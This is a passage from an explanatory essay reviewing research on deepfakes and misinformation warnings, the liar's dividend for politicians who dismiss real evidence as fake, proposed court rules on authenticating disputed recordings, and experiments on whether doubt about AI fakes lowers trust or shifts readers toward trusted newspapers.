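In a June 2025 talk, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfänder and Altay said it was not yet clear whether such training helps people tell true information from false or just makes them more sceptical. They cited a 2023 reanalysis in which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games did not make people better at telling the two apart.

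### Do warnings do more damage than fakes?

Nordot describes an experiment in which Toni van der Meer, Michael Hameleers and Jakob Ohme showed 1,305 Americans different materials, including misinformation, warnings about it and fact-checks, and then asked them to rate factual news. Participants found the factual news less credible after seeing misinformation or warnings, but not after seeing fact-checks.

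That result conflicts with Altay and colleagues' finding that the number of false headlines people saw did not affect how they rated headlines. One possible reason is that van der Meer's team covered only two topics and left out the news sources, so participants had little to judge by except their general level of suspicion.

Across the experiments, a single warning looks more likely than a single fake to lower belief in something true. Warnings clearly lowered such belief in the experiments by Ternovski's and Hoes's teams and lowered it slightly in those by Tulin's, whereas even a feed of mostly false headlines did not lower it in Altay's. But this comparison is biased against warnings, because researchers who study them usually test belief in true items within minutes, while Vaccari and Chadwick, who studied a fake, asked only about the fake and about trust in general.

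How much doubt fakes and warnings each cause also depends on how many people see them. In March 2021, Ternovski and colleagues searched five of the most popular American news sites for articles about deepfakes. They found 11,700, of which 62.5% contained words such as "threat" or "danger". Political deepfakes were still uncommon, so far more people had probably read about deepfakes than had watched a deceptive one. Warnings therefore likely caused most of whatever doubt existed at the time.

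A viewer who grew suspicious of every political video in 2020 was overestimating the danger, but the same suspicion of an anonymous war clip may be about right in 2026, when fakes about wars and health reach millions of people. Warnings about fakes have also become more accurate. The experiments cannot show how much suspicion is justified outside the study, because the researchers chose how many of the items were fake.

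### Suspicion of human writers

With text, people often doubt who wrote something rather than whether it is true. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes a 2019 experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues asked people how much they trusted Airbnb hosts based on their profiles. Readers trusted the hosts about equally whether all the profiles were labeled as written by AI or all were labeled as written by humans. But when the labels were mixed, readers trusted the hosts with "AI" profiles significantly less, which researchers call the replicant effect. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) lists similar losses of trust in chats, online dating and email.

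A plausible explanation is that readers can infer something about a host from AI use only when other hosts write for themselves. If so, the penalty may fade as AI writing becomes normal. The penalty also doesn't appear everywhere. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* reports none for text messages.

The replicant effect is selective rather than general distrust. It harms honest writers when readers mistake their writing for AI text, which happens easily. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written personal profiles with 50% to 52% accuracy, which is about chance. People who use language models for writing every day do much better, while others rely on misleading signs such as wordiness or grammatical errors.

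*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) shows how such signs can mislead. Two groups of people wrote short opinion pieces about remote work, and only one group learned beforehand that an AI detection tool would analyse the text. In 1,999 comparisons, 251 judges chose which of two pieces a human had written. They picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time, but their choices were unrelated to which writers had used AI, so they must have been responding to other differences in the writing.

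This kind of suspicion now appears in public book reviews, though at a modest rate. Dibia examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, collected in early 2026. In about 4.4% of them, the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and about 3% for all other books combined. Gardening books had the second-highest rate, at 5.7%. Because the sample consists of prominent negative reviews, the rate among all readers is presumably lower.

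Some of the accusations were well founded. In these cases, several reviewers of the same book independently pointed to concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist or passages that read like pasted chatbot replies. Other reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing, which may damage a human author's reputation even if the reviewer doesn't mean it literally.

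Suspicion also did not always spoil a book's overall reception. The book that drew the most accusations still averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI. But a wrongly accused author can do little to rebut the charge, because nothing on an Amazon page lets a buyer verify whether a person or an AI wrote the book.

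## Who gains when real evidence can be dismissed as fake?

Suspicion of AI can only hurt an honest author, but it may help a politician escape accountability for embarrassing remarks caught on tape. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) named this benefit the liar's dividend. A liar can benefit without making a fake or proving that somebody else did, as long as the audience knows that convincing fakes exist. Warnings about deepfakes could therefore increase the dividend even while deepfakes remain rare.

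*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes two ways in which calling a true story fake could help a politician. First, it could create uncertainty about the facts. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos from 2012 and people should be patient. Second, it could rally supporters against the accuser. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, said his opponents were releasing "phony" tapes of him to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony, although experts had confirmed that recordings of him insulting women and Black people were real.

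Creating uncertainty works by making people doubt evidence, as the distrust thesis predicts. Rallying supporters can work even when they trust everything their own side tells them.

### Five experiments with real scandals

Schiff and colleagues tested both strategies on 15,287 American adults in five online experiments between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some participants read a transcript and others watched the video. Participants then saw either no response from the politician or a false claim, written by the researchers, that the story was misinformation or the video was a deepfake. One version of the claim appealed to uncertainty about what is real, and the other blamed political opponents.

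Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table shows how many standard deviations higher their combined score was than when the politician stayed silent.

| False claim | Text, Feb. 2021 | Text, Nov. 2022 | Video, Feb. 2021 | Video, Nov. 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 | no clear change | no clear change |
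| Rallying supporters | +0.15 | +0.21 | no clear change | +0.14 |

Two more experiments used only text. Across all four, the average gain was 0.17 for creating uncertainty and 0.21 for rallying supporters, which political psychologists would consider a medium effect. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read the transcript said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% for one who lied.

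Rallying worked best on the politician's own party, raising support by 0.28 standard deviations, but it also raised support by 0.17 among people who favoured the other party. The researchers had expected it to work mainly on the politician's own party. The gain among independents was not clearly different from the gain in the politician's own party. Creating uncertainty seemed to work a little less well on the other party than on everyone else. Members of the politician's own party moved on average from neutral to supportive, while members of the other party moved only from strong opposition to ordinary opposition, which probably wins few votes.

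The false claims failed against video in three of the four tests. The exception came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. Deepfakes were also better known by then. The share of participants who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8%. The comparison between text and video isn't perfect, because a politician who calls a video a deepfake implies that someone deliberately made it, while one who denies a written story only has to say it is false. Still, the claims worked least well against video, the evidence that deepfakes were supposed to make easy to deny.

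Another experiment compared the claim of misinformation with a flat denial and an apology, all in response to text. The claim of misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. The flat denial earned 0.05 more than the apology, though that difference may be due to chance, as may the difference between the two lies. The experiments therefore show that politicians gain support by lying, but not that mentioning misinformation adds much. Schiff and colleagues point out that flat denials may work better now than they used to, which the experiment couldn't test.

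### Doubt without general distrust

The false claims had no clear effect on trust in the media in any of the four experiments that compared them with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, but it was also 0.09 lower after a flat denial. The most likely explanation is that an apology *raises* trust in the media by confirming what journalists reported. A politician can therefore escape blame for a true story without making the public more cynical about news in general, and surveys of trust in the media would not detect the harm. However, one false claim is limited exposure, and only 23% to 33% of participants trusted the media in the first place, so many had little trust to lose.

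Three of the experiments found no clear effect on participants' belief in the scandals, perhaps because those who agreed that "the story" was true could have meant either the scandal or the politician's answer to it. In the fifth experiment, the researchers asked whether the politician "really said" the words in question.

| Response to the written story | Believed the politician said it | Unsure | Did not believe it |
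|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 44% | 31% | 25% |
| Creating uncertainty | 36% | 36% | 29% |
| Rallying supporters | 35% | 38% | 28% |

After either kind of false claim, the share of people who believed the true story was 8 or 9 points lower, and extra "unsure" answers accounted for more than half of the difference. This is some of the better evidence for the thesis, because the false claims replaced true belief with doubt more often than with false belief. Even the rallying statement had this effect, although it encouraged people to take sides.

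Fact-checking may cancel the benefit. In the second experiment, the politician's gain disappeared among participants who also read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim. But the gain without a fact-check was only 0.08 standard deviations, so there was little to cancel. Participants also read each denial seconds after learning of the scandal, which probably made it more effective than it would be days later. But a politician in office could repeat the denial and have allies repeat it too.

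### A newer test with video

Schiff and colleagues collected all their data before most people had used an AI video generator. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) thought it premature to conclude that video resists false denials. Schiff's participants had found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. In early 2024, Grohmann and colleagues showed each of 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state legislators, who both slurred their words and paused often. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk, then read a statement in which the politician either apologized or called the video a deepfake.

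Participants rated the two politicians' leadership ability higher after the false deepfake claim (4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale) than after the apology (2.97 and 3.01). They were also more likely to think that someone had manipulated the video. Trust in the media again did not change.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the study had no group in which the politician stayed silent. A politician who apologizes for an incident like this loses respect by admitting to it, so much of the gap may come from the harm of confessing rather than the benefit of lying. The study's analysis supports this explanation, since the belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. The sample was also small and mostly students, who were judging foreign politicians they had little reason to know.

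A less prominent result is more worrying. Even after the politician had apologized, participants gave one of the two videos an average rating of 4.09 on a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), where 4 meant undecided. If that result holds more widely, many viewers now start out undecided about genuine footage of a stranger, and a false denial needs to create less doubt than it did in 2021. The experiment also predates the realistic video generators of 2025, so the effect could be larger now.

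### Denials in courts, politics and war

Documented cases show who makes these claims and what defeats them, though they rarely show how many people were persuaded.

In a lawsuit against the City of Troy, New York, the defence lawyer told the jury that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Furman's (2026) *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* cites the case as an example of what lawyers may not do. The defendant won, but in 2021 a judge reversed the judgment because the lawyer had no basis for the claim. Nobody can tell whether the jurors believed the claim. The reversal shows that the lawyer had given no reason to doubt the videos, but it doesn't prove they were genuine. A lawyer could have made the same claim decades earlier, without AI.

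According to the encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend*, Tesla's lawyers in a lawsuit over a fatal crash tried to keep Elon Musk's earlier claims about self-driving safety out of the case by suggesting that the recordings might be deepfakes. One recording was of Musk speaking to an audience at a 2016 conference. In 2023 the judge rejected the argument, which would have let any famous person disown their public statements.

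In Ontario, a man stood trial for impersonating a police officer and for obstructing and assaulting an officer during a traffic stop. CANTECH Law's *That’s not me, that’s a deepfake!* (2026) reports that the officer's body camera and the camera in his car had both recorded the whole encounter, but the accused questioned whether the recordings were authentic. In 2025 the judge accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected the claim because nothing supported it. Two defendants on trial for the attack on the US Capitol also disputed video evidence against them, according to National Magazine's *AI in the courtroom*.

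Politicians can dismiss real evidence without having to persuade a judge. In 2025 Donald Trump said that a video of maintenance work at the White House was AI-generated, after his own staff had confirmed that it was real. Winsome Marketing's *Trump's Conflicting Claims About White House Video* notes that he also admitted he might blame AI on purpose in future. The staff's statement settled the facts and little was at stake, so the case is mainly evidence of how easily a politician can make such a claim.

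Commentators sometimes overstate AI's role in ordinary denials. Poynter's *The real threat of AI is the collapse of trust* describes a pattern of "deny, invoke AI, move on". Its example is a White House press secretary who told a reporter that Trump had not mixed up Greenland and Iceland, although video showed him doing so repeatedly. In the article's account, the press secretary did not mention AI.

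Doubt about real evidence can benefit people who did not raise it. Metodo Viral's *AI-fueled disinformation* describes a video from the protests in Iran before the 2026 war, which shows a protester sitting peacefully in the street in front of heavily armed police. The New York Times confirmed that the video was authentic. Doubt about it helps the Iranian authorities, whoever started it. The people who called Netanyahu's café video a deepfake damaged him rather than protecting him from a scandal, because he wanted the public to believe the footage. Reuters' checks of the location and date settled the matter only for those who trusted Reuters. Some months earlier, Citizen Lab had uncovered an Israeli-backed campaign that used AI-made videos to urge Iranians to overthrow their rulers. Such a campaign gives people a reason to doubt genuine videos from the same side later.

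An official can complain about AI fakes without denying anything real. Four days after riots in France in October 2026, Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he did not identify the images. Some may well have been fake, since real and fabricated pictures often circulate together. But nobody can check a claim about unidentified images, and it leaves viewers free to dismiss whichever pictures they dislike.

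### How often is the disputed recording real?

The human rights organization Witness has the most relevant casework. In 2023 it set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups with forensic experts who analyse suspicious material. Its investigations have covered countries such as Sudan, Ukraine, Mexico, Cambodia and Ghana, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*. In a submission to Meta's Oversight Board, WITNESS (2026) reported that about one third of the cases the experts analysed involved authentic media falsely labelled as AI-generated.

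This is the share of real recordings among cases referred to the force, not among all disputed recordings. People refer a case when it matters and they can't resolve it themselves, so the force sees few obvious fakes and few recordings that a journalist can confirm with a phone call. But for cases this hard, the figure shows that treating every suspicious recording as fake would throw out a good deal of real evidence.

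Detection software is of limited help. The tools are very accurate on clean recordings, such as the video WITNESS (2025) describes in which a person spoke straight to the camera with clear audio and no background noise. But most manipulated media online are messier, and poor footage, several layers of editing and less common languages all make the tools less effective. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, also found that detection still lagged behind the generators.

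A detection tool's errors matter more to someone trying to prove that a recording is real than to someone trying to expose a fake. Suppose that 100 disputed recordings are real and 200 are fake, and that the tool judges 90% of each kind correctly. It is right about 180 of the 190 recordings it labels fake (95%) and 90 of the 110 it labels genuine (82%). If poor footage lowers its accuracy to 70%, a "fake" label is still right 82% of the time, but a "genuine" label is right only 54% of the time. If the tool labels an investigator's shaky phone video of an atrocity genuine, the odds that the video is real are therefore only slightly better than even.

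### Who pays for the proof?

Anyone can write "that's AI" under a video in a few seconds, while the people who want to use the video have to find out where it came from. One clip that was easy to verify shows the actor Mel Gibson criticizing two California politicians. For Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026), a fact-checker ran the footage through six detection tools, traced it to a podcast from the summer of 2025 and found other reporting of what Gibson had said. The podcast is the strongest evidence, because six tools may all make the same mistake on the same footage. The fact-checker had a famous speaker, a known programme and press coverage to work with, none of which a bystander who films a killing in a war zone has.

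Witness's partners have said since 2018 that they lack timely and reliable tools. For a human rights group, delay may be almost as bad as disbelief, since a government that calls footage fake only needs the doubt to last until people stop paying attention. A large news agency can compare a café's interior with its own file photographs, but a small newsroom that can't do this may have to drop the story. The public would then also miss a true report, even though no reader had doubted it.

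National Magazine predicts that judges will depend on experts in digital manipulation, which will raise the cost of trials for all sides. The International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* warns that resolving false claims of fakery can also cause delay. A litigant with more money can therefore gain by falsely calling real evidence fake, even if the judge would eventually reject the claim, because the other side may settle first.

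### What courts require

A party in court, unlike a social media user, usually can't discredit a recording just by calling it fake. In March 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, released a survey of federal judges. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* (2026) concludes from it that an unsupported "deepfake" objection would fail in most federal courtrooms.

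Rule 901, the current federal rule on authenticity, requires the side offering evidence to provide only enough proof for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what that side says it is. In May 2026 the committee that drafts the evidence rules decided against changing the rule for now. Few courts had faced the problem, and only fifteen respondents to the survey reported having dealt with deepfake issues. The low number suggests that the liar's dividend has so far been a minor problem in federal courts, though it wouldn't include cases that settled because one side threatened to challenge the evidence.

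The committee has nevertheless prepared a draft, Rule 901(c), in case it needs one. The draft would work in two steps:

1. The party who calls an item AI-made must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it. Saying that deepfakes exist is not enough.
2. If they succeed, the party offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury never sees it.

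The challenger would also have to give notice before trial, so the other side has time to respond. In a note on the draft, the committee explains that the second step has a stricter test because anyone can now make a deepfake with little effort or money. It adds that a witness vouching for the item will not usually be enough at that stage, since the witness may have been fooled too.

The first step would stop the easiest form of the liar's dividend. It would do less against a rich litigant who can pay an expert to find oddities in a genuine file, because the other side would then need its own expert. It could also hurt an honest defendant who faces an excellent fake and can't afford to show what is wrong with it. No threshold protects everyone, because a stricter one would help that defendant's opponent and a looser one would help liars.

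The draft note also deals with lawyers who try to make a jury distrust all digital evidence. Judges can exclude material offered for that purpose as confusing or misleading. In a 2019 case, a federal appeals court agreed that the defence could not show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. Judges can also limit lawyers' closing arguments, and the committee cites the reversal in the Troy case as an example of what may happen if a lawyer ignores those limits.

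All of these rules rely on people being able to judge authenticity, or at least to notice when they can't. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes a forthcoming article that identifies this as an unstated premise of the federal rules. If jurors can't tell real recordings from fakes, they may believe a confident denial over a genuine recording, even after a judge has admitted the recording.

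The committee planned to hear from technologists and lawyers at a symposium in October 2026 before deciding whether it needs the draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about burdens on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI.

Canada has chosen guidance instead of new law. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarizes advice to judges on what the council calls the "deepfake defence", the claim that evidence is fake. Judges should neither accept this claim merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it out of hand. They should look for specific support, such as unexplained edits, gaps in a file's history, a missing original or a reason for someone to fabricate the evidence.

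The Canadian guidance also distinguishes whether a file has been altered from whether it shows a real event, two questions that lawyers easily confuse. Storage records may show that nobody has changed a file since it was saved, but they can't show that the scene was real. A witness who received a video from someone else can confirm having the file but can't vouch for what it shows. Judges may use a detection tool's result only as an aid, and a party who relies on one should bring an expert to explain its method and error rates. That is sensible given how the tools perform on poor footage, but a person with a genuine recording may still have to pay for an expert to defend it.

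## Does doubt make people withdraw, or turn to sources they trust?

A judge has to rule on a disputed video, but someone who sees one on a phone can ignore it, stop following the news altogether, or rely more on a newspaper or broadcaster that checks its material. The case that distrust is the main harm becomes much stronger if people mostly withdraw. If they mostly move to better sources, some doubt about AI could leave them better informed.

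### A quiz for newspaper readers

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test, a randomized experiment at the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest newspaper apart from the tabloids. In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited website visitors and subscribers to take a short picture quiz. About half of the 17,199 participants saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had generated. The others saw pairs of real photographs and had to name the countries where they were taken.

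Participants answered 28% of the questions on the AI quiz correctly, when guessing among the four options would have given 25%. On the geography quiz they got 88% right. Afterwards, those who took the AI quiz were 0.3 standard deviations more concerned about disinformation and trusted the news 0.1 standard deviations less. They trusted all six outlets and platforms in the survey less, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself.

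Trust fell only slightly. Campante and colleagues (2026) put the average fall at 0.05 standard deviations in July 2026 slides on the experiment. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by about 0.02 points from 2.91, and trust in the tabloid Bild by about 0.05 from 0.82.

Yet people who had taken the AI quiz read the newspaper more. The researchers could link about 6,000 participants to records of their browsing and subscriptions. Over the next three days, the AI group visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than the geography group, or about one extra visit per person every nine days. From the sixth day on, the difference was no longer statistically clear. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Five months later, about 4% of the geography group had cancelled, compared with about 3% of the AI group. The researchers estimate that keeping these subscribers would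 be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

The extra visits did not come through social media, and participants did not read more articles about AI. The effects were larger among people who found the AI quiz hard, as one would expect if doubt about their own judgement sent them to the newspaper. This is only suggestive, because the researchers did not assign difficulty at random. But frustration with a hard quiz probably isn't the explanation, because people who found the geography quiz hard behaved much like those who found it easy.

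Campante and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which readers want accurate information. AI fakes add an error of size $\Delta$ to what an ordinary source reports, but a careful newspaper can keep the added error down to $\alpha\Delta$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the fakes reduce the newspaper's usefulness to a reader from 9 to 8, and a social media feed's from 6 to 3. The reader trusts both less, but the newspaper's advantage has grown from 3 points to 5, so demand for it can rise.

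The example also shows when people would withdraw. If a reader could spend the same half hour on something worth 8.5 points, they would have chosen the newspaper before the fakes arrived but would choose the other activity now. For a person who has only the feed, the value of following the news has halved. The growing advantage of good sources helps only people who have a good source and still think the news is worth their time.

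### Can subscribers stand for everyone?

About 94% of the participants already subscribed to the Süddeutsche Zeitung, and about half were 60 or older. On average, they rated their trust in the newspaper near the top of the scale, so they already had a trusted source to turn to when the quiz unsettled them.

Differences within the sample suggest how much this matters. The table compares participants who read the newspaper most with those who read it least.

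| | Light readers | Heavy readers |
|---|---|---|
| Average visits a day | 0.35 | 11.5 |
| Rise in concern after the AI quiz (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Change in daily visits over five days | none | +0.26 |
| Change in share still subscribing after five months | no clear change | +1.5 points (borderline) |

The quiz worried heavy and light readers equally, but only the heavy readers responded by reading more. It is therefore doubtful that the same warning would lead someone who rarely reads a newspaper to a good one. The light readers did not withdraw either, but at one visit every three days they had little reading to give up. The effect did not require an interest in politics, since participants with less interest in political news increased their visits, while those with more interest showed no clear change.

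An experiment with a broader public found little response of any kind. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. The image made little difference to how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter, and participants remembered poorly where the picture had come from. The study tested a news outlet's own use of AI pictures, which is a milder reason for doubt than a fake meant to deceive. Still, it suggests that many people pay too little attention to a picture's origin for it to change what they read.

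The German team has since run a larger trial. According to its public registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), the researchers divided about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers into three equal groups. In late September and early October 2025, they emailed one group an article on how to recognize deepfake videos, with a quiz, and another a link to a different story. The third group received no email. The 2026 slides don't include the results. The trial should measure the effect on subscribers much more precisely, but it cannot show what non-subscribers would do. It also combines a warning with useful training, so readers might stay subscribed because the newspaper taught them something.

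The slides also include a February 2026 survey with a different and much smaller sample. In that survey, the AI quiz had no detectable effect on concern or on trust in any outlet. The effect may not last, or readers may have learned about AI fakes in the meantime, so that a quiz no longer surprised them. This sample is even less representative of the public, since its average trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung was 2.997 out of 3.

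Emily Thorson's *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* provides better evidence about people who don't subscribe to a quality newspaper, although it predates generative AI. In spring 2019 Thorson recruited 3,507 Americans who roughly matched the census in age and other characteristics. Some rated their interest in six headlines, five of them about misinformation, while others saw six headlines about elections or none. People who saw no headlines estimated that misinformation made up 61% of news on social media, 52% on television and 42% in newspapers. Those who saw the misinformation headlines gave a higher estimate for social media but lower estimates for television and newspapers.

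Thorson's explanation is that such coverage reminds people why journalistic norms, such as checking sources, are valuable. The coverage also had no measurable effect on trust in politicians or on people's confidence that they can understand and take part in politics. Lowering that confidence is an obvious way doubt could make people withdraw, so this result is modest evidence against withdrawal. But participants answered minutes after reading a few headlines, and the study did not record what they read the following week.

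The German quiz lowered trust in the newspaper that ran it, whereas Thorson's headlines raised trust in newspapers. One likely reason is that the headlines mostly blamed social media, while the quiz showed readers that they themselves had misjudged what they saw. Fakes that imitate trusted outlets, such as the false RTÉ bulletin in Ireland, could weaken the contrast between newspapers and social media that Thorson's effect depends on.

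In Thorson's baseline figures, people estimated that two fifths of newspaper reports were misinformation. By the narrower measure of visits to unreliable websites, fake news was about 1% of the news Americans saw at the time. Even allowing for what that measure misses, people were probably already far too suspicious, years before anyone could generate a convincing video from a written prompt.

### The effort of doubting everything

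Doubt takes effort even when it leads to the right answer. In an interview with UC Davis, Cuihua (Cindy) Shen, a professor of communication there, said that believing what we see used to save us from questioning every picture. She considers constant scepticism inefficient because it burdens each user with a problem that platforms and the makers of fakes have caused. She compares online information to a reservoir that a few polluters can ruin for everyone.

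Shen argues this point but doesn't measure how much effort people put into checking. Still, a rough calculation shows that few people could keep up constant scepticism. Someone who sees 50 pictures a day and checks each for two minutes would need an hour and 40 minutes. Nearly everyone will look for a shortcut, such as relying on an outlet that does the checking, believing whatever suits them, or scrolling past. Paying for a newspaper saves effort as well as reducing error, which may be part of why the German readers kept their subscriptions. For someone without such an outlet, scrolling past takes no effort, so doubt could make them disengage without making them cynical.

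### What surveys show about trust and avoidance

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans since 1972 whether they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". Most of the figures below come from Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* (2025) and *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low*, and the latest comes from Fischer's *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (2026).

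| Year | Americans with a great deal or fair amount of trust |
|---|---|
| 1970s | 68–72% |
| 1997 | 53% |
| 2004 | 44% |
| 2016 | 32% |
| 2018 | 45% |
| 2020 | 40% |
| 2023 | 32% |
| 2024 | 31% |
| 2025 | 28% |
| 2026 | 33% |

Most of the decline in media trust happened before people had heard of deepfakes. Trust was slightly higher in September 2026 than in 2023, although AI images and video had become far more realistic and common. *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) attributes the latest rise mainly to Republicans, whose trust went from 8% to 22% in a year, while Democrats' went from 51% to 50%. If AI fakes were the main influence on trust, they should have pushed both parties in the same direction. The figures suggest that politics has a much larger effect, though AI could still be keeping trust lower than it would otherwise be.

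Outside the United States, the recent trend is less encouraging. The Reuters Institute at Oxford surveys news audiences in 48 markets each year for its Digital News Report. On the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Jim Egan and Richard Fletcher, who co-wrote the report, said that 37% of people now trust most news most of the time, down from 40% in each of the previous two years and the lowest figure in about ten years of measurement. Trust fell significantly in 29 markets and rose in one. But it had fallen steeply in many countries before the Covid pandemic, recovered briefly, and then held fairly steady for several years, including the period when hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots and image generators. The fall in 2026 came after realistic video generators became widely available, so AI may have contributed, but so may wars, elections and attacks on the press.

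News avoidance also began rising before generative AI. The share of people who said they sometimes or often avoided the news was 29% in 2017 and 38% in the Institute's 2022 report, which was based on a survey done months before ChatGPT's release. In 2026 it was 42%, about the same as a year earlier. So about nine of the 13 points of increase came before ChatGPT, although the set of countries surveyed changed over the years.

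In the same 2022 report, the most common reason people gave for avoiding the news was too much coverage of politics and Covid (43%), followed by the news's bad effect on their mood (36%). The news was untrustworthy or biased according to 29%, and the same share said the amount of it wore them out. Distrust therefore causes some withdrawal, but most avoiders did not mention it, and those who complained of bias were not necessarily worried about fakes. A general question about avoidance doesn't show how many people now avoid the news because they can't tell what is real.

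The share of people interested in news has also dropped by about 15 percentage points in five years, from close to two thirds to less than half. Egan said the most interested and frequent users now make up 20% to 25% of the audience, but those who remain are as loyal and enthusiastic as before. The share of casual users, who have little interest in news, has grown from 16% to about a quarter. This resembles the split among the Süddeutsche Zeitung's readers. A newspaper could keep its keenest subscribers, and even gain from their worries about AI, while a growing part of the public pays less attention to any newspaper.

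### How could anyone attribute a change to AI?

Trust in news can fall because people change what they read, even if nobody becomes more suspicious of any source. Suppose people rate their trust in the established outlets they use at 60 out of 100 and in what they see on social media at 20. If they get 70% of their news from established outlets and the rest from social media, their average trust is 48. If the established outlets' share falls to 40%, average trust falls to 36, though their opinion of each source hasn't changed. Fletcher thinks something like this may be happening. Trust in individual news brands has mostly fallen less steeply than trust in news overall, and trust has declined more in countries where social media use for news has grown most. If he is right, part of what looks like generalized distrust in surveys is a shift towards sources that people have good reason to doubt.

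Fletcher also said that separating causes that change at the same time takes special kinds of data. To attribute a change to AI, researchers would need to compare people who differ in their exposure to AI fakes but are otherwise alike. For example, they could give some volunteers, chosen at random, a tool that hides AI-made pictures and videos from their feeds for several months, then compare both groups' trust, news reading and knowledge of events. If trust fell by 3 points among people who saw the fakes and by 2 among those who did not, the fakes would account for only 1 point of the fall.

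Such a trial would miss any effect of knowing that fakes exist, since both groups would still hear about them from friends and the news. To measure that effect, researchers could compare countries where a new video generator launched at different times, provided nothing else important changed on the same dates. They would also have to follow the same people over time, because surveying different people each time can show a change in the average but not whether the people who started to doubt are the ones who stopped reading.

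A trial should also record which sources people turn to instead. Someone who spends 20 fewer minutes getting news from TikTok and 10 more reading a good newspaper is probably better informed, but a measure of total news minutes would count them as withdrawing.

### Governments that spread confusion on purpose

Some governments were filling the public sphere with unreliable material long before AI could, so their citizens' reactions are a rough historical test. Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews of the research organization RAND gave the Russian version its best-known name in *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (2016). They describe propaganda that is fast, repetitive and spread across many channels, with no commitment to truth or even consistency. Much of their argument, which draws on earlier psychological research, concerns why this propaganda persuades people. For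 example, repetition makes a claim familiar, and several apparent sources make it seem better supported. They also say that it confuses and overwhelms its audience, and people often cite the paper as evidence that propaganda works by causing confusion. Paul and Matthews did not measure what Russian audiences believed.

After Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russian media offered several incompatible explanations, blaming a Ukrainian fighter jet, a Ukrainian missile and a failed attempt to shoot down Vladimir Putin's plane. International investigators later concluded that MH17 was hit by a missile from a Russian military unit, fired from territory that pro-Russian separatists held. When the Levada Center, an independent Russian polling organization, asked Russians about the crash in July 2014, about four in five blamed Ukrainian forces, with some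 choosing the missile and others the jet. Only about 3% blamed the separatists. If contradictory lies mainly produce disbelief, as Arendt expected, most Russians should have said they did not know what had happened.

The stories named different weapons but the same culprit, and most people seem to have believed the claim about the culprit. Some people polled in an authoritarian country may give the answer they think is safe, so the true share of believers could be lower. Even so, this looks much more like mass false belief than mass doubt.

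Votes are less likely than survey answers to reflect caution about what to tell a pollster. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (2018), Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas compared places in Ukraine near the Russian border that could receive Russian television with similar places that could not. In the 2014 elections, Russian television increased the vote for parties and candidates friendlier to Russia. The effect was strongest among voters who already leaned towards Russia, and the broadcasts may have backfired among those with strong pro-Western views. The broadcasts therefore persuaded and divided their audience, which would not have happened if people had stopped believing anything.

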